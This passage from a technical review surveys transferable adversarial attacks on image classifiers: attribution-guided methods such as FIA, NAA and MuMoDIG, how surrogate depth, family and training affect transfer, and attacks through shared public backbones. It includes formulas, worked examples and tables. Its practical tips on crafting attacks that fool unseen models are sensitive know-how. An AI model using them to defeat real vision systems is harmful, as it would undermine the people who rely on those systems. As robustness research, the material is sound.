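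Other papers give examples of networks relying on different parts of an image. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes a targeted attack that used VGG-16 to make a picture pass for a marmoset. The attack concentrated on the lower part of a flower crown, but three target networks recognised marmosets from very different regions, and the image fooled none of them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) also finds that the heat maps of adversarial images differ between surrogate and target, and suggests that this limits transfer. These examples don't contradict the first set, because networks may use the same region to identify a cat in an ordinary photograph but respond to different faint changes as signs of a marmoset.

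Explanation methods can disagree even on a single network. On ResNet-50, Huang and Kong found that integrated gradients had the same sign as the plain gradient at 68% of pixels on average, compared with 50% for random signs. A version that integrates along a randomly zigzagging path agreed at only 58%, but adversarial images made with it transferred better. Huang and Kong point out that close agreement with the surrogate's gradient strengthens an attack only against the surrogate.

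### Attacks on attention maps

Attack on Attention, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the heat map itself. It computes a map h(x, y) by passing the score for label y back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. It then alters the picture to lower

$$L_{\text{AoA}}(x) = \log\|h(x, y_{\text{ori}})\|_1 - \log\|h(x, y_{\text{sec}})\|_1 - \lambda L_{\text{ce}}(x, y_{\text{ori}})$$

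Here y_ori is the correct label, y_sec is the label the network ranks second, L_ce is the ordinary classification loss, and λ is 1000. If the two maps have totals of 8 and 4, the logarithmic part is log 2, or about 0.69. It is zero when the totals are equal.

They compared this loss with simpler ones on images made against ResNet-50 and tested on seven other convolutional networks. The average transfer rates, calculated from their results, vary widely:

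| What the attack changes | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only (PGD) | 44.1% |
| Total of the correct label's map, lowered | 48.3% |
| Correct label's map, moved away from its original position | 48.2% |
| Difference between the two maps' totals | 37.8% |
| Difference between the logarithms of the totals | 54.1% |
| Logarithmic difference and classification loss (full attack) | 57.4% |

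Attacking attention doesn't guarantee better transfer, since the plain difference loss used the same heat maps as the logarithmic loss and still did worse than PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which compares the network's outputs for the correct label and its closest rival, averaged 44.5%. The logarithmic loss makes a similar comparison using heat maps and scored ten points higher, which suggests that the maps can help if the loss uses them well.

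Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) proposed a related attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*. According to Huang and Kong, it computes its map from gradients with respect to the outputs of the network's neurons. It pushes the map as far as possible from the original picture's, and a second loss term pushes the prediction towards a wrong label.

### Feature importance averaged over masked copies

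The feature-importance-aware attack (FIA) works on a middle layer of the surrogate instead of a heat map over the pixels. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a raw gradient mixes features of the object with noise specific to one network. They therefore blank out random pixels in N copies of the picture and add up the gradients gₙ of the correct label's score with respect to the layer's features:

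$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n}{\big\|\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n\big\|_2}, \qquad L_{\text{FIA}}(x') = \sum_j \Delta_j\, f_j(x')$$

The value f_j(x′) is the activation of feature j on the altered image. Lowering the loss weakens features that support the correct label and strengthens those that count against it. The idea is that gradients of object features stay similar across copies, while those of noise features fluctuate and cancel out.

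For example, suppose a surrogate has two pixels, with values of 100 and 60 out of 255, and a layer with two features, f₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and f₂ = 3x₁ + x₂. One full iteration runs as follows:

1. On three masked copies, the gradients with respect to the two features are (2, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −2). They add up to (4, −3), which has length 5, so Δ = (0.8, −0.6).
2. The features of the original picture are 220 and 360, so the loss is 0.8 × 220 − 0.6 × 360 = −40.
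3. Brightening pixel 1 by one unit changes the loss by 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1. Brightening pixel 2 by one unit changes it by 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +1.
4. The attack divides this gradient, (−1, 1), by the sum of its absolute values to get (−0.5, 0.5). It would add the direction accumulated so far, but there is none in the first iteration.
5. With a budget of 16 spread over ten iterations, each pixel moves by 1.6 in the direction that lowers the loss. Pixel 1 rises to 101.6 and pixel 2 falls to 58.4. The features become 218.4 and 363.2, and the loss falls to −43.2.

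The next iteration keeps the same Δ and repeats from step 2. If the gradient on the unmasked picture was (1, 1), an attack using only that picture would have darkened both pixels. Averaging over masked copies reversed the change to pixel 1.

### Neuron attribution

The weights in FIA are average gradients, which can be close to zero when a feature's effect has levelled off. To avoid this, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of integrated gradients to a middle layer. Its neuron-attribution attack (NAA) follows a straight path from a black image to the real one and estimates how much of the change in the output passed through each neuron.

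An exact answer requires a separate gradient for each neuron at each point on the path, nearly a million per step by their estimate. They reduce the work by treating the network before the layer and the network after it as uncorrelated along the path, so that the average of a product equals the product of the averages. The attribution of neuron j is then approximately

$$A_j \approx \big(f_j(x) - f_j(0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_j}\Big(\frac{m}{n}x\Big)$$

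where F is the network's output and f_j(0) is the neuron's activation on the black picture. The approximation can be inexact. Suppose the path has two points, the output's gradients are 1 and 3, and the neuron's changes are 2 and 4. The average product is (2 + 12)/2 = 7, but the product of the averages is 2 × 3 = 6. Both parts of the network respond to the same brightening picture, so some correlation seems likely. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that ignoring it may even help transfer, by keeping the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely.

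The NAA paper also tested giving positive and negative attributions different weights, and exaggerating large or small values, but the unmodified sum of all attributions worked best. The black-picture term in that sum is constant, so it doesn't affect the attack's gradient. NAA's loss therefore differs from FIA's only in the weights, which NAA computes by averaging gradients over dimmed copies of the picture instead of masked ones.

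Later attacks modify parts of these methods. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the straight path with a non-linear adversarial one to estimate the neurons' importance more accurately. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reuses FIA's masked averages in targeted attacks, computing one set for the label the attacker wants and another for the original label.

### Integrated gradients as a direction of attack

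Huang and Kong use integrated gradients directly as the direction in which to change the pixels. With a black baseline, each step of their attack is

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathrm{IG}(x^t)\big)$$

followed by a projection back into the budget. They call the attack TAIG-S when the path from black to the picture is straight, and TAIG-R when it zigzags. TAIG-R adds random noise at 30 points on the path.

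Taking the sign of the integrated gradient removes most of what makes it an attribution. No pixel is darker than a black baseline, so for any pixel above zero the sign depends only on the average gradient along the path. TAIG-S therefore in effect follows the average gradient of dimmed copies of the image, and Huang and Kong describe it as a form of data augmentation. A pixel that is exactly black, however, has an integrated gradient of zero, so the attack never changes it. This matters little in most photographs, but on MNIST it would leave nearly all of the background unchanged.

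In 2023, Ma, Li and colleagues added momentum to this idea in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks via Momentum Integrated Gradients*. Their attack, MIG, scales each integrated gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, adds the result to the direction accumulated in earlier steps, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total.

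In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024), Ren, Zhao and colleagues showed how much these attacks depend on the baseline. When they averaged integrated gradients over several arbitrary baselines, a common way to get better explanations, the average transfer rate from ResNet-18 to seven other networks fell from 50.8% to 7.9%, and the attack fooled ResNet-18 itself on only 18.6% of the images.

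The three-pixel classifier from the theory section helps explain this. An attack on it has to brighten the third pixel, whose attribution is negative with a black baseline and positive with a grey one. Subtracting the attribution's sign therefore brightens the pixel with the black baseline but darkens it with the grey one.

Their own attack, MuMoDIG, therefore uses only baselines that are no brighter than the picture at any pixel. It creates them by randomly grouping each colour channel's values and replacing every value with the lowest in its group. It also resizes, pads, rotates or otherwise distorts copies of the picture before computing gradients, and discards any path on which a pixel would get darker.

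### Transfer rates by type of target

The table gives average transfer rates, first for the comparison attack and then for the attack that uses attributions. The averages come from the papers' individual results. Budgets are L-infinity limits out of 255, and a dash means the main experiments didn't include that type of target.

| Attack | Surrogate | Budget | Comparison attack | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Adversarially trained networks |
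|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Attention | ResNet-50 | 25.5 | PGD | 44.1% → 57.4% | – | 25.3% → 38.8% |
| FIA | Inception-v3 | 16 | Momentum | 36.7% → 74.0% | – | 15.9% → 43.8% |
| NAA | Inception-v3 | 16 | Momentum | 37.9% → 81.5% | – | 16.6% → 51.4% |
| TAIG-R | ResNet-50 | 12.75 | Momentum with resized inputs | 42.5% → 85.9% | – | – |
| MuMoDIG | ResNet-18 | 16 | MIG | 68.5% → 90.0% | 37.5% → 62.3% | 45.8% → 51.9% |

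The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the images, targets and comparison attacks differ. Chen and colleagues also stopped each attack once the root-mean-square change per pixel exceeded 7. In their row, the rates against adversarially trained networks come from versions of both attacks that average gradients over dimmed copies of each image. In the TAIG-R row, the zigzag version of integrated gradients replaces the gradient in the comparison attack.

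All five attacks improved transfer between convolutional networks by at least 13 points. The gains are smaller when compared with the strongest attack that doesn't use attributions. FIA reached 74.0%, which is 37 points above the plain momentum attack but only 12.5 above an attack that combines resized inputs with patches of noise. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MuMoDIG reached 90.0% on convolutional networks and 62.3% on transformers. SIA, which only transforms different blocks of the image, reached 88.0% and 57.2% in the same tests. With Swin-T, a vision transformer, as the surrogate, MuMoDIG averaged 73.0% over all targets, slightly below the 74.5% for an attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

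The choice of surrogate model can matter more than the use of attributions. In experiments by Wang, Guo and colleagues, the plain momentum attack had an average success rate of 85.2% against five convolutional networks when its images were made on VGG-16. FIA, which uses attributions, averaged 74.5% against the same five networks when its images were made on Inception-v3.

Transfer to vision transformers varied with the target. MuMoDIG images made on ResNet-18 fooled Swin-T 75.1% of the time but ViT-B only 43.5%. Ren and colleagues also ran NAA from ResNet-18, and its success rate averaged 39.5% across the four transformers. The rates from 2020 to 2022 therefore come from an easier task than attacking a model whose architecture is unknown.

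MuMoDIG's 51.9% success rate on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 probably overstates its effect. The version with arbitrary baselines fooled an ordinary ResNet-101 on only 6.6% of the pictures but still scored 40.7% on the ResNet-50, probably because the ResNet-50 mislabels around 40% of the pictures without an attack. If so, MuMoDIG fooled it on roughly a fifth of the pictures it otherwise labels correctly.

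Other networks with strong adversarial training show a similar pattern. In experiments by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, five attacks scored between 41.5% and 46.8% on a network trained against PGD, and NAA scored highest. Chen and colleagues used VGG19 to turn all 50,000 ImageNet validation images into an adversarial set called DAmageNet. This set raised the error of NASNet-Large from 17.8% to 86.3%, but it raised the error only from 32.2% to 35.4% for a ResNeXt-101 that combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its features.

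The much larger gains for FIA and NAA are against adversarially trained Inception networks, most of which had trained on images made against other models. NAA's lead over FIA on these targets is uncertain. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report an average of 39.4% for FIA from Inception-v3, but FIA's original paper reports 43.8%, so NAA's lead may be closer to 8 points than 12. The two papers used different image samples, which could explain part of the difference.

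Every experiment in the table used ImageNet pictures. The results are therefore evidence of transfer between architectures, but they don't show whether attributions would also help with digits, faces or medical scans.

### Attribution, averaging or the choice of layer

FIA differs from a plain momentum attack in three ways: it works on a middle layer, weights features by importance, and averages the weights over masked copies. Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested NRDM, which pushes the same layer's features as far as possible from their original values without weighting them. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of the layer's contribution.

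| Surrogate | Momentum attack on the output | NRDM, unweighted features | FIA, weighted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 96.0% |

Moving to a middle layer added 6 or 7 points on two surrogates but subtracted 10 on VGG-16, while the weights added 17 to 30 points. The choice of layer still matters in weighted attacks, and both FIA and NAA transferred best from middle layers. When NAA targeted the deepest layers, it worked best against the surrogate itself but transferred less well, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

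Another experiment replaced FIA's averaged weights with the gradient from the original image alone. The averaged weights did much better in every case, so averaging accounts for much of the gain. Averaging over more masked copies helped up to a point, and Wang, Guo and colleagues settled on 30. Masking half of the pixels sharply reduced the attack's success, presumably because too little of the object remained visible.

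These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The attack masked 30% of the pixels for ordinary networks and 10% for defended ones because those settings worked best on those targets. The final layer was also chosen according to results. An attacker with no access to the target would have to choose these settings without seeing which ones worked. Shuffling the averaged weights among the features would be a useful control because it would separate the effect of knowing which features matter from the effect of having uneven weights.

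The evidence for averaging is even clearer with integrated gradients. Ren and colleagues began with one distorted copy of each picture, one baseline and one point on the path, then increased each of these numbers separately. The table shows the average transfer rate from ResNet-18 to seven other networks.

| What they increased | 1 | 6 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the integration path | 59.2% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
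| Baselines | 59.2% | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| Distorted copies | 59.2% | 74.2% | 82.8% |

Adding points to the path helped least, and almost all of the benefit came from the first six. If attribution quality were the main cause of transfer, adding points should have helped most, because it makes the integral more accurate. Ren and colleagues explain that neighbouring points on the path differ only in brightness, so their gradients are very similar and tend to overfit the surrogate in the same way. The standard MuMoDIG attack computes its gradients at a single point on each path, which is hard to see as an accurate attribution, although the attack derives from an attribution method.

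Huang and Kong also found a large benefit from varied copies. At a budget of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, the straight path averaged 31.7% and the noisy zigzag path 52.8%. LinBP, an attack that uses no attributions and skips some of the surrogate's non-linear steps when it computes gradients, averaged 47.1%. The benefit from varied copies fits the earlier finding that averaging a surrogate's gradient over nearby points brings it closer to the target's.

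They also replaced the gradient with integrated gradients inside three existing attacks. At the same budget, integrating along a straight path added 9, 15 and 18 points, and integrating along a zigzag path added 16, 25 and 36. The replacement seems to work in more than one attack, but each step averages about 30 gradients instead of one. A fair control would average 30 gradients from noisy copies of the image, without defining a path.

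In Huang and Kong's tests of TAIG-R, images made on Inception-v3 transferred noticeably less well than those made on the other networks. The paper prints the Inception-v3 average as 90.69%, but the rates beside it average 70.69%. Huang and Kong's conclusion that TAIG-R performs similarly on different surrogates therefore needs correcting, although their printed averages run from 88.1% to 93.3%.

Attack on Attention gives the best evidence that attributions can add something beyond averaging gradients. PGD with gradients averaged over dimmed copies reached 58.0% on the seven convolutional targets, about the same as the attention attack without averaging. Combining the two gave 71.8%, so the heat maps added about 13 or 14 points whether or not the attack averaged its gradients. However, when Huang and Kong later tested the attention attack on other pictures and targets at a budget of 0.05,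 it averaged 35.2%, while an attack that only averages over dimmed copies averaged 44.8%. How much the heat maps help seems to depend on the attack's settings, the targets, or both.

### Using transferable attacks to improve attributions

Researchers have also done the reverse and used adversarial attacks to compute attributions. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AttEXplore++, which multiplies the change in each pixel by its gradient at each step of an attack. The pixel's attribution is the sum of these products over all steps. The adversarial image replaces the black baseline, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline.

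Zhu and colleagues tested AttEXplore++ on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Their main measure, the insertion score, tracks the network's confidence as pixels return to a blank picture in order of importance, and higher is better. On Inception-v3, AttEXplore++ scored 0.534 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.227. AttEXplore++ did worse on the deletion score, which tracks confidence as important pixels disappear and should be low. It scored 0.050, against 0.027 for integrated gradients. Zhu and colleagues consider insertion more reliable because removing pixels can mislead a network in the same way as an adversarial change.

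They conclude that more transferable attacks produce better attributions, but transferability alone doesn't predict how well an attack explains a network. On Inception-v3, MIG had a much higher insertion score than the basic iterative attack, 0.534 against 0.406. SIA, which transforms blocks of the image, scored only 0.395, although it transferred far better than MIG in tests by Ren and colleagues, averaging 70.4% against 50.8% when the attacks were crafted on ResNet-18. MIG may do well here because it averages gradients along a path that changes only the image's brightness, whereas SIA rearranges the image's content.

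## Experiments that vary model size and architecture

In the attribution experiments, images made on one surrogate often transferred much better than images made on another. To find out why, researchers have to keep the dataset fixed and change only the networks. A target's size may affect how easily it is fooled, and a surrogate's size may affect how well its images transfer. Size may also matter little, with transfer depending mostly on how similar the two networks are. Most experiments on these questions used gradient attacks, so applying their results to explanation-guided attacks usually takes some inference.

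### Regularisation at a fixed size

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the digits 8 and 9 using six learning algorithms, each in a high-complexity and a low-complexity version. Their two neural networks each had two hidden layers of 50 units, and therefore the same number of parameters. They differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which was 0 for the complex network and 0.01 for the simple one. The researchers trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

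At an L2 budget of 1, attacks with full access did more damage to the complex version of each classifier. This comparison excludes random forests, which have no gradients to attack. Images made on the simple version transferred better. The p-values were below 0.01, which means that the results went the same way in all ten repetitions. A second dataset, of Android apps, gave similar results, though two p-values were 0.02, which corresponds to nine repetitions out of ten. Both effects are therefore consistent, but the tests don't measure their size. The two neural networks had the same number of parameters, so comparing models by parameter count can miss both effects.

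Demontis and colleagues used only gradient attacks, but their results for random forests are relevant to sparse explanation-guided attacks. The forests were easy to fool on digits and much harder to fool on apps. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the result by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. The L2 attack on digits changed nearly every pixel, so it was likely to affect every tree this way, while the L1 attack on apps changed only a few features and would rarely affect them all. A target that seems vulnerable to a dense attack may therefore resist a sparse one.

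### Depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wu, Zhu, Tai and E varied size more directly in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They trained fully connected networks with up to eight hidden layers of 500 units on all ten MNIST digits, and attacked them with one-step FGSM at an L-infinity budget of 40/255. The table gives the transfer rates.

| Hidden layers in surrogate | Target with 0 | Target with 2 | Target with 4 | Target with 8 |
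|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 52.9% | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

Changing the surrogate's depth shifted the transfer rate by up to 34 percentage points for a given target, while changing the target's depth shifted it by less than 5 points for a given surrogate. Increasing the surrogate from two hidden layers to eight, or from about 0.65 million parameters to 2.15 million, cut the transfer rate to the four-layer target from 48.3% to 29.0%.

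The table doesn't show how often each set of images fooled its own surrogate. FGSM may have worked badly on the deepest network, in which case its images were weak against every model and not just too specific to one. The results for the network with no hidden layers are also uncertain, though the trend holds without them. That network is a linear classifier, which usually mislabels about 8% of MNIST digits, but Wu, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy above 98% for all their networks.

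On CIFAR-10, FGSM images made on ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers fooled a DenseNet 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3% of the time, respectively. Between ResNets, the rate did not always fall as the source network got deeper. Images made on the 56-layer network fooled the 20-layer one 66.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for images made on the 44-layer network.

A surrogate can also be too weak. LeNet, a small early convolutional network, labelled only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and images made on it fooled the DenseNet just 28.7% of the time. Images made on the 20-layer ResNet fooled LeNet 25.4% of the time, but LeNet mislabels 23.1% of the pictures without any attack, so almost nothing transferred if the rate covers all the test pictures. Wu, Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend small surrogates only among networks that are already accurate. These experiments tested only FGSM, so the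 same depth effect may not hold for attacks that use SHAP or integrated gradients.

### Size and family on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wu, Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 pictures that every network they examined had labelled correctly. They took a smaller and a larger network from each of three families and ran a five-step gradient attack with an L-infinity budget of 15/255. Averaging their results separates the effects of surrogate size, target size and family:

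| Smaller → larger network | As surrogate, tested on the other two families | As target, with images from the other two families | Average transfer between the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-101 | 49% → 43% | 43% → 32% | 50% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-16 | 16% → 17% | 54% → 51% | 91% |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-161 | 58% → 56% | 32% → 26% | 76% |

The larger network was harder to attack in all three families. This seems to contradict Demontis and colleagues, but they raised complexity by removing regularisation from a network of fixed size. A larger ImageNet network is usually also deeper and more accurate, and it may resemble the surrogate less. As a surrogate, the larger network was somewhat worse in two families and no different in the third.

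Architecture family affected transfer more than model size did. Adversarial images made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Similarity between the two networks can't fully explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested a wider range of models, with 18 ImageNet networks from seven families and 0.5 to 144 million parameters. They tested transfer in both directions between every pair, for 306 combinations. With iterative FGSM, nearly all adversarial images transferred between ResNets of different depths and within the DenseNet and VGG families. Transfer to other families was often much worse.

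The exceptions were VGG-16 and VGG-19, whose images transferred best to the other networks under every attack Su and colleagues tried. Wu, Zhu and colleagues had found their VGGs to be the worst surrogates, but their versions included batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training. Su and colleagues also used a budget of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times that of Wu, Zhu and colleagues. The budget is unlikely to explain the disagreement on its own, because images from the feature-importance attack by Wang, Guo and colleagues transferred much better from VGG-16 than from Inception-v3 at only 16/255. This result also suggests that VGG-16's advantage can extend to an attack that uses attributions. Batch normalisation is a plausible cause, but testing this would require adding it to one VGG and changing nothing else. *The Relationship Between Network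 Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the field still needs consistent and fair ways to compare transferability.

Noisy gradients were part of the reason attacks transferred poorly from the VGGs with batch normalisation. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues averaged gradients over noisy copies of each picture, transfer from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121 rose from 27.1% to 57.5%. The attacks with and without averaging both computed 100 gradients per picture, so extra computation doesn't explain the increase. Transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 also rose, from 56.5% to 84.3%, so most of the gap between the two directions remained. The averaging comes from SmoothGrad, a method for making gradient maps easier to interpret, so this experiment partly tests an attribution technique on several surrogates.

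Su and colleagues' transfer rates are less useful for judging how the target's size affects transfer. They calculated the rates over all the images made on a surrogate, apparently including ones that the target already mislabelled before the attack. Their smallest MobileNet is 41.5% accurate, so it would look easy to fool even without an attack. They also cropped images that were too large for a target, and cropping alone can cause mistakes.

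### Why parameter counts mislead

AlexNet has 60 million parameters and ResNet-v2-152 has 60.6 million, yet AlexNet has 8 layers and an ImageNet accuracy of 56.9%, while the ResNet has 152 layers and an accuracy of 77.8%. Su and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity change that made each network give a randomly chosen wrong label. For the networks that were most robust at their level of accuracy, they fitted

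$$\text{smallest change} = 0.029 \ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 0.062$$

with pixel values from 0 to 1. The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.018 for ResNet-v2-152. Two networks of equal size can therefore differ by a factor of two in how much change they withstand. They fitted the line to only six networks, which they selected for their robustness, so it doesn't predict the result for an arbitrary classifier. MobileNet-0.50-160 has nearly the same accuracy as AlexNet, at 59.1%, but was one of the most vulnerable networks they tested.

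Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks withstood slightly larger changes. Accuracy also rose with depth, so even comparisons within a family don't isolate the effect of size.

A better design holds accuracy roughly constant. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, excluding any trained on extra data or on another network's outputs. They attacked 5,000 images using 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and for each pair of networks counted only the images that both had classified correctly. Their similarity score is the logarithm of the transfer rate in per cent, averaged over the two directions of transfer.

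They also trained many copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The percentages in the table are their average scores converted back into typical transfer rates, assuming a natural logarithm.

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
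| Training method, such as the augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture, averaged over all 69 networks | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Changing how a ResNet-50 was trained, while keeping the same number of parameters, cut transfer from about 69% to 26%. Published networks of different sizes often also differ in training method, so anyone who simply compares them can easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of size.

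Hwang and colleagues then sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the much wider Wide ResNet-50 fell into one group, and two sizes of the transformer DeiT fell into another. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with the transformer Swin-T, and both begin by dividing the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Of 13 design features, the basic type of architecture best predicted similarity, and the design of the first layer was also a strong predictor. An attacker who can guess how the target processes its input may therefore gain more from matching that processing than from matching the target's size.

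The score can't show which of two networks is the better surrogate, because rates of 58.7% and 15.9% between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 would give the same score as 37.3% in both directions. Hwang and colleagues found that scores from PGD correlated highly with scores from several other attacks, including ones designed for transfer. "Vision transformer" seems too broad a category to predict transfer for these attacks or for attribution-based ones. The evidence for attribution-based attacks is more limited and comes from MuMoDIG, whose images fooled Swin-T much more often than ViT-B.

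### Slightly robust surrogates

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* offers an explanation for why a little adversarial training improves a surrogate while a lot makes it worse. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, it measures the surrogate's smoothness and the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Smoothness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction. As the adversarial training budget grows, the surrogate becomes smoother, but its gradient points further away from those of ordinary targets. At small budgets, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment.

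Smoothness should also make attributions steadier. If the curvature is never more than σ, moving the picture by a distance r changes the gradient by at most σr. For r = 0.5, lowering σ from 4 to 1 reduces the maximum change from 2 to 0.5. A map of important pixels computed from gradients at the start of an attack would therefore remain accurate for longer. This would help EG-Booster, which computes its SHAP values only once. But a heavily trained surrogate could produce very stable maps of pixels that an ordinary target doesn't rely on. The benefit to attributions is inferred from measurements of gradients and would need its own test.

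Other training choices change how well a surrogate works. The paper tests Mixup, CutMix and Cutout, which blend pictures or remove parts of them, and label smoothing, which softens the correct labels. All four common techniques reduced the similarity between gradients and made transfer worse. Transfer was worst with the techniques that produced the most accurate surrogates, so the advice to prefer accurate networks has limits. The way researchers usually train vision transformers may therefore be part of the reason they are poor surrogates. The paper's better surrogates came from combining a penalty on input gradients with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights around which the loss is flat.

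Higher capacity seems to reduce transfer when both networks are robust. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred less well between two wide networks trained against PGD than between two simple ones. They enlarged the surrogate and the target together, so we can't tell which network's size caused the drop.

### Using more surrogates instead of larger ones

Recent work has put more effort into attacking many surrogates at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and tested the images on seven other networks of the Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt types. The attacks had to produce a chosen label, such as "cat" or "ship", on 100 pictures with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The success rate followed

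$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target network and the chosen label. Each doubling of T adds the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%. In tests that accepted any wrong label, they had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to keep the success rate from levelling off.

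Liu and colleagues suggest that a large set of surrogates leads the attack to features that many networks share. A larger set is also more likely to include a network similar to the target, which could explain part of the gain. Their surrogates included ResNets and Twins, a type of transformer. In the groups that Hwang and colleagues found, ResNeXt-50 is with the ResNets, and Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are with Twins. If 4 of the 64 surrogates closely resembled a given target, a random choice of 8 would include at least one of them 42% of the time, and a choice of 32 would do so 94% of the time. Repeating the experiment without surrogates that closely resemble the target would separate the two explanations.

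Success also depends on how the attack combines surrogates. With a plain momentum attack, the gradients of different networks increasingly cancelled out as more networks were added, and success rose more slowly than under the logarithmic law. The law held for attacks that reduce this cancellation. Liu and colleagues worked with gradients, but attributions from many surrogates could cancel in the same way if an attacker simply averaged them, since their signs can differ between networks.

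Attacks that use only a few surrogates still succeed much less often against transformers than against convolutional networks. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a momentum attack with four surrogates succeeded on 78.9% of images against VGG-19 and 77.8% against DenseNet-121, but only 29.9% against ViT-B and 33.9% against Swin-B. With three surrogates, the rates for the two transformers were 27.1% and 28.5%. The paper's own method uses only some of the surrogates at each step. With two at a time, it reached 29.7% and 32.7%, close to the four-surrogate results, and cut the running time from 5.4 minutes to 3.1. Neither of these newer papers overturns the older evidence against very deep surrogates, because they change the number of surrogates, not the size of each one. But with their methods, the choice of any single surrogate matters less for an attacker who can run dozens.

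## Transfer between models that share a backbone and between image domains

The comparisons of size and architecture used networks that researchers had mostly trained separately. Many classifiers are more closely related because their developers started from the same public backbone. An attacker who downloads that backbone can make adversarial images without knowing the target's labels, and can develop the attack on images from another domain, such as paintings or X-rays. An attribution map is harder to transfer because it usually explains one label.

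### One feature extractor, many heads

Write the target as h(B(x)), where h is the head and B(x) is the backbone's list of features. Suppose the head is linear and gives label c the score v_c·B(x). An attack that changes the picture to x′ shifts the features by d = B(x′) − B(x). Label c overtakes the correct label y if

$$(v_c - v_y)\cdot d > (v_y - v_c)\cdot B(x)$$

The right-hand side is the correct label's original lead. The attacker doesn't know the head's weights v, but the shift d is the same for every head that shares the frozen backbone. For example, suppose an attack moves a picture's features from (3, 1) to (1, 2). The table shows the effect on three heads with two labels each.

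| Head | Weights for the two labels | Scores before | Scores after | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| B | (1, −1) and (0, 0.5) | 2 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 | Yes |
| C | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 | No |

The heads don't need to share labels, so head A could separate cats from dogs while head B separates photographs from drawings. But a large shift doesn't guarantee success, because head C's predicted label stays the same.

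Full fine-tuning weakens the attack because the target no longer computes the same features as the public backbone. Suppose one backbone feature is 2x₁ + x₂. Darkening both pixels by 0.1 lowers it by 0.3. If fine-tuning changes the feature to 2x₁ − x₂, the same darkening lowers it by only 0.1. An attacker with full access to the target could still lower it by 0.3 by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second, so the target is no safer against that attacker.

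The original backbone may also be a better surrogate than another model fine-tuned from it. If two developers change its weights by similar amounts in unrelated directions, their models are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the original. But distance between weights is only a rough guide to how well attacks transfer.

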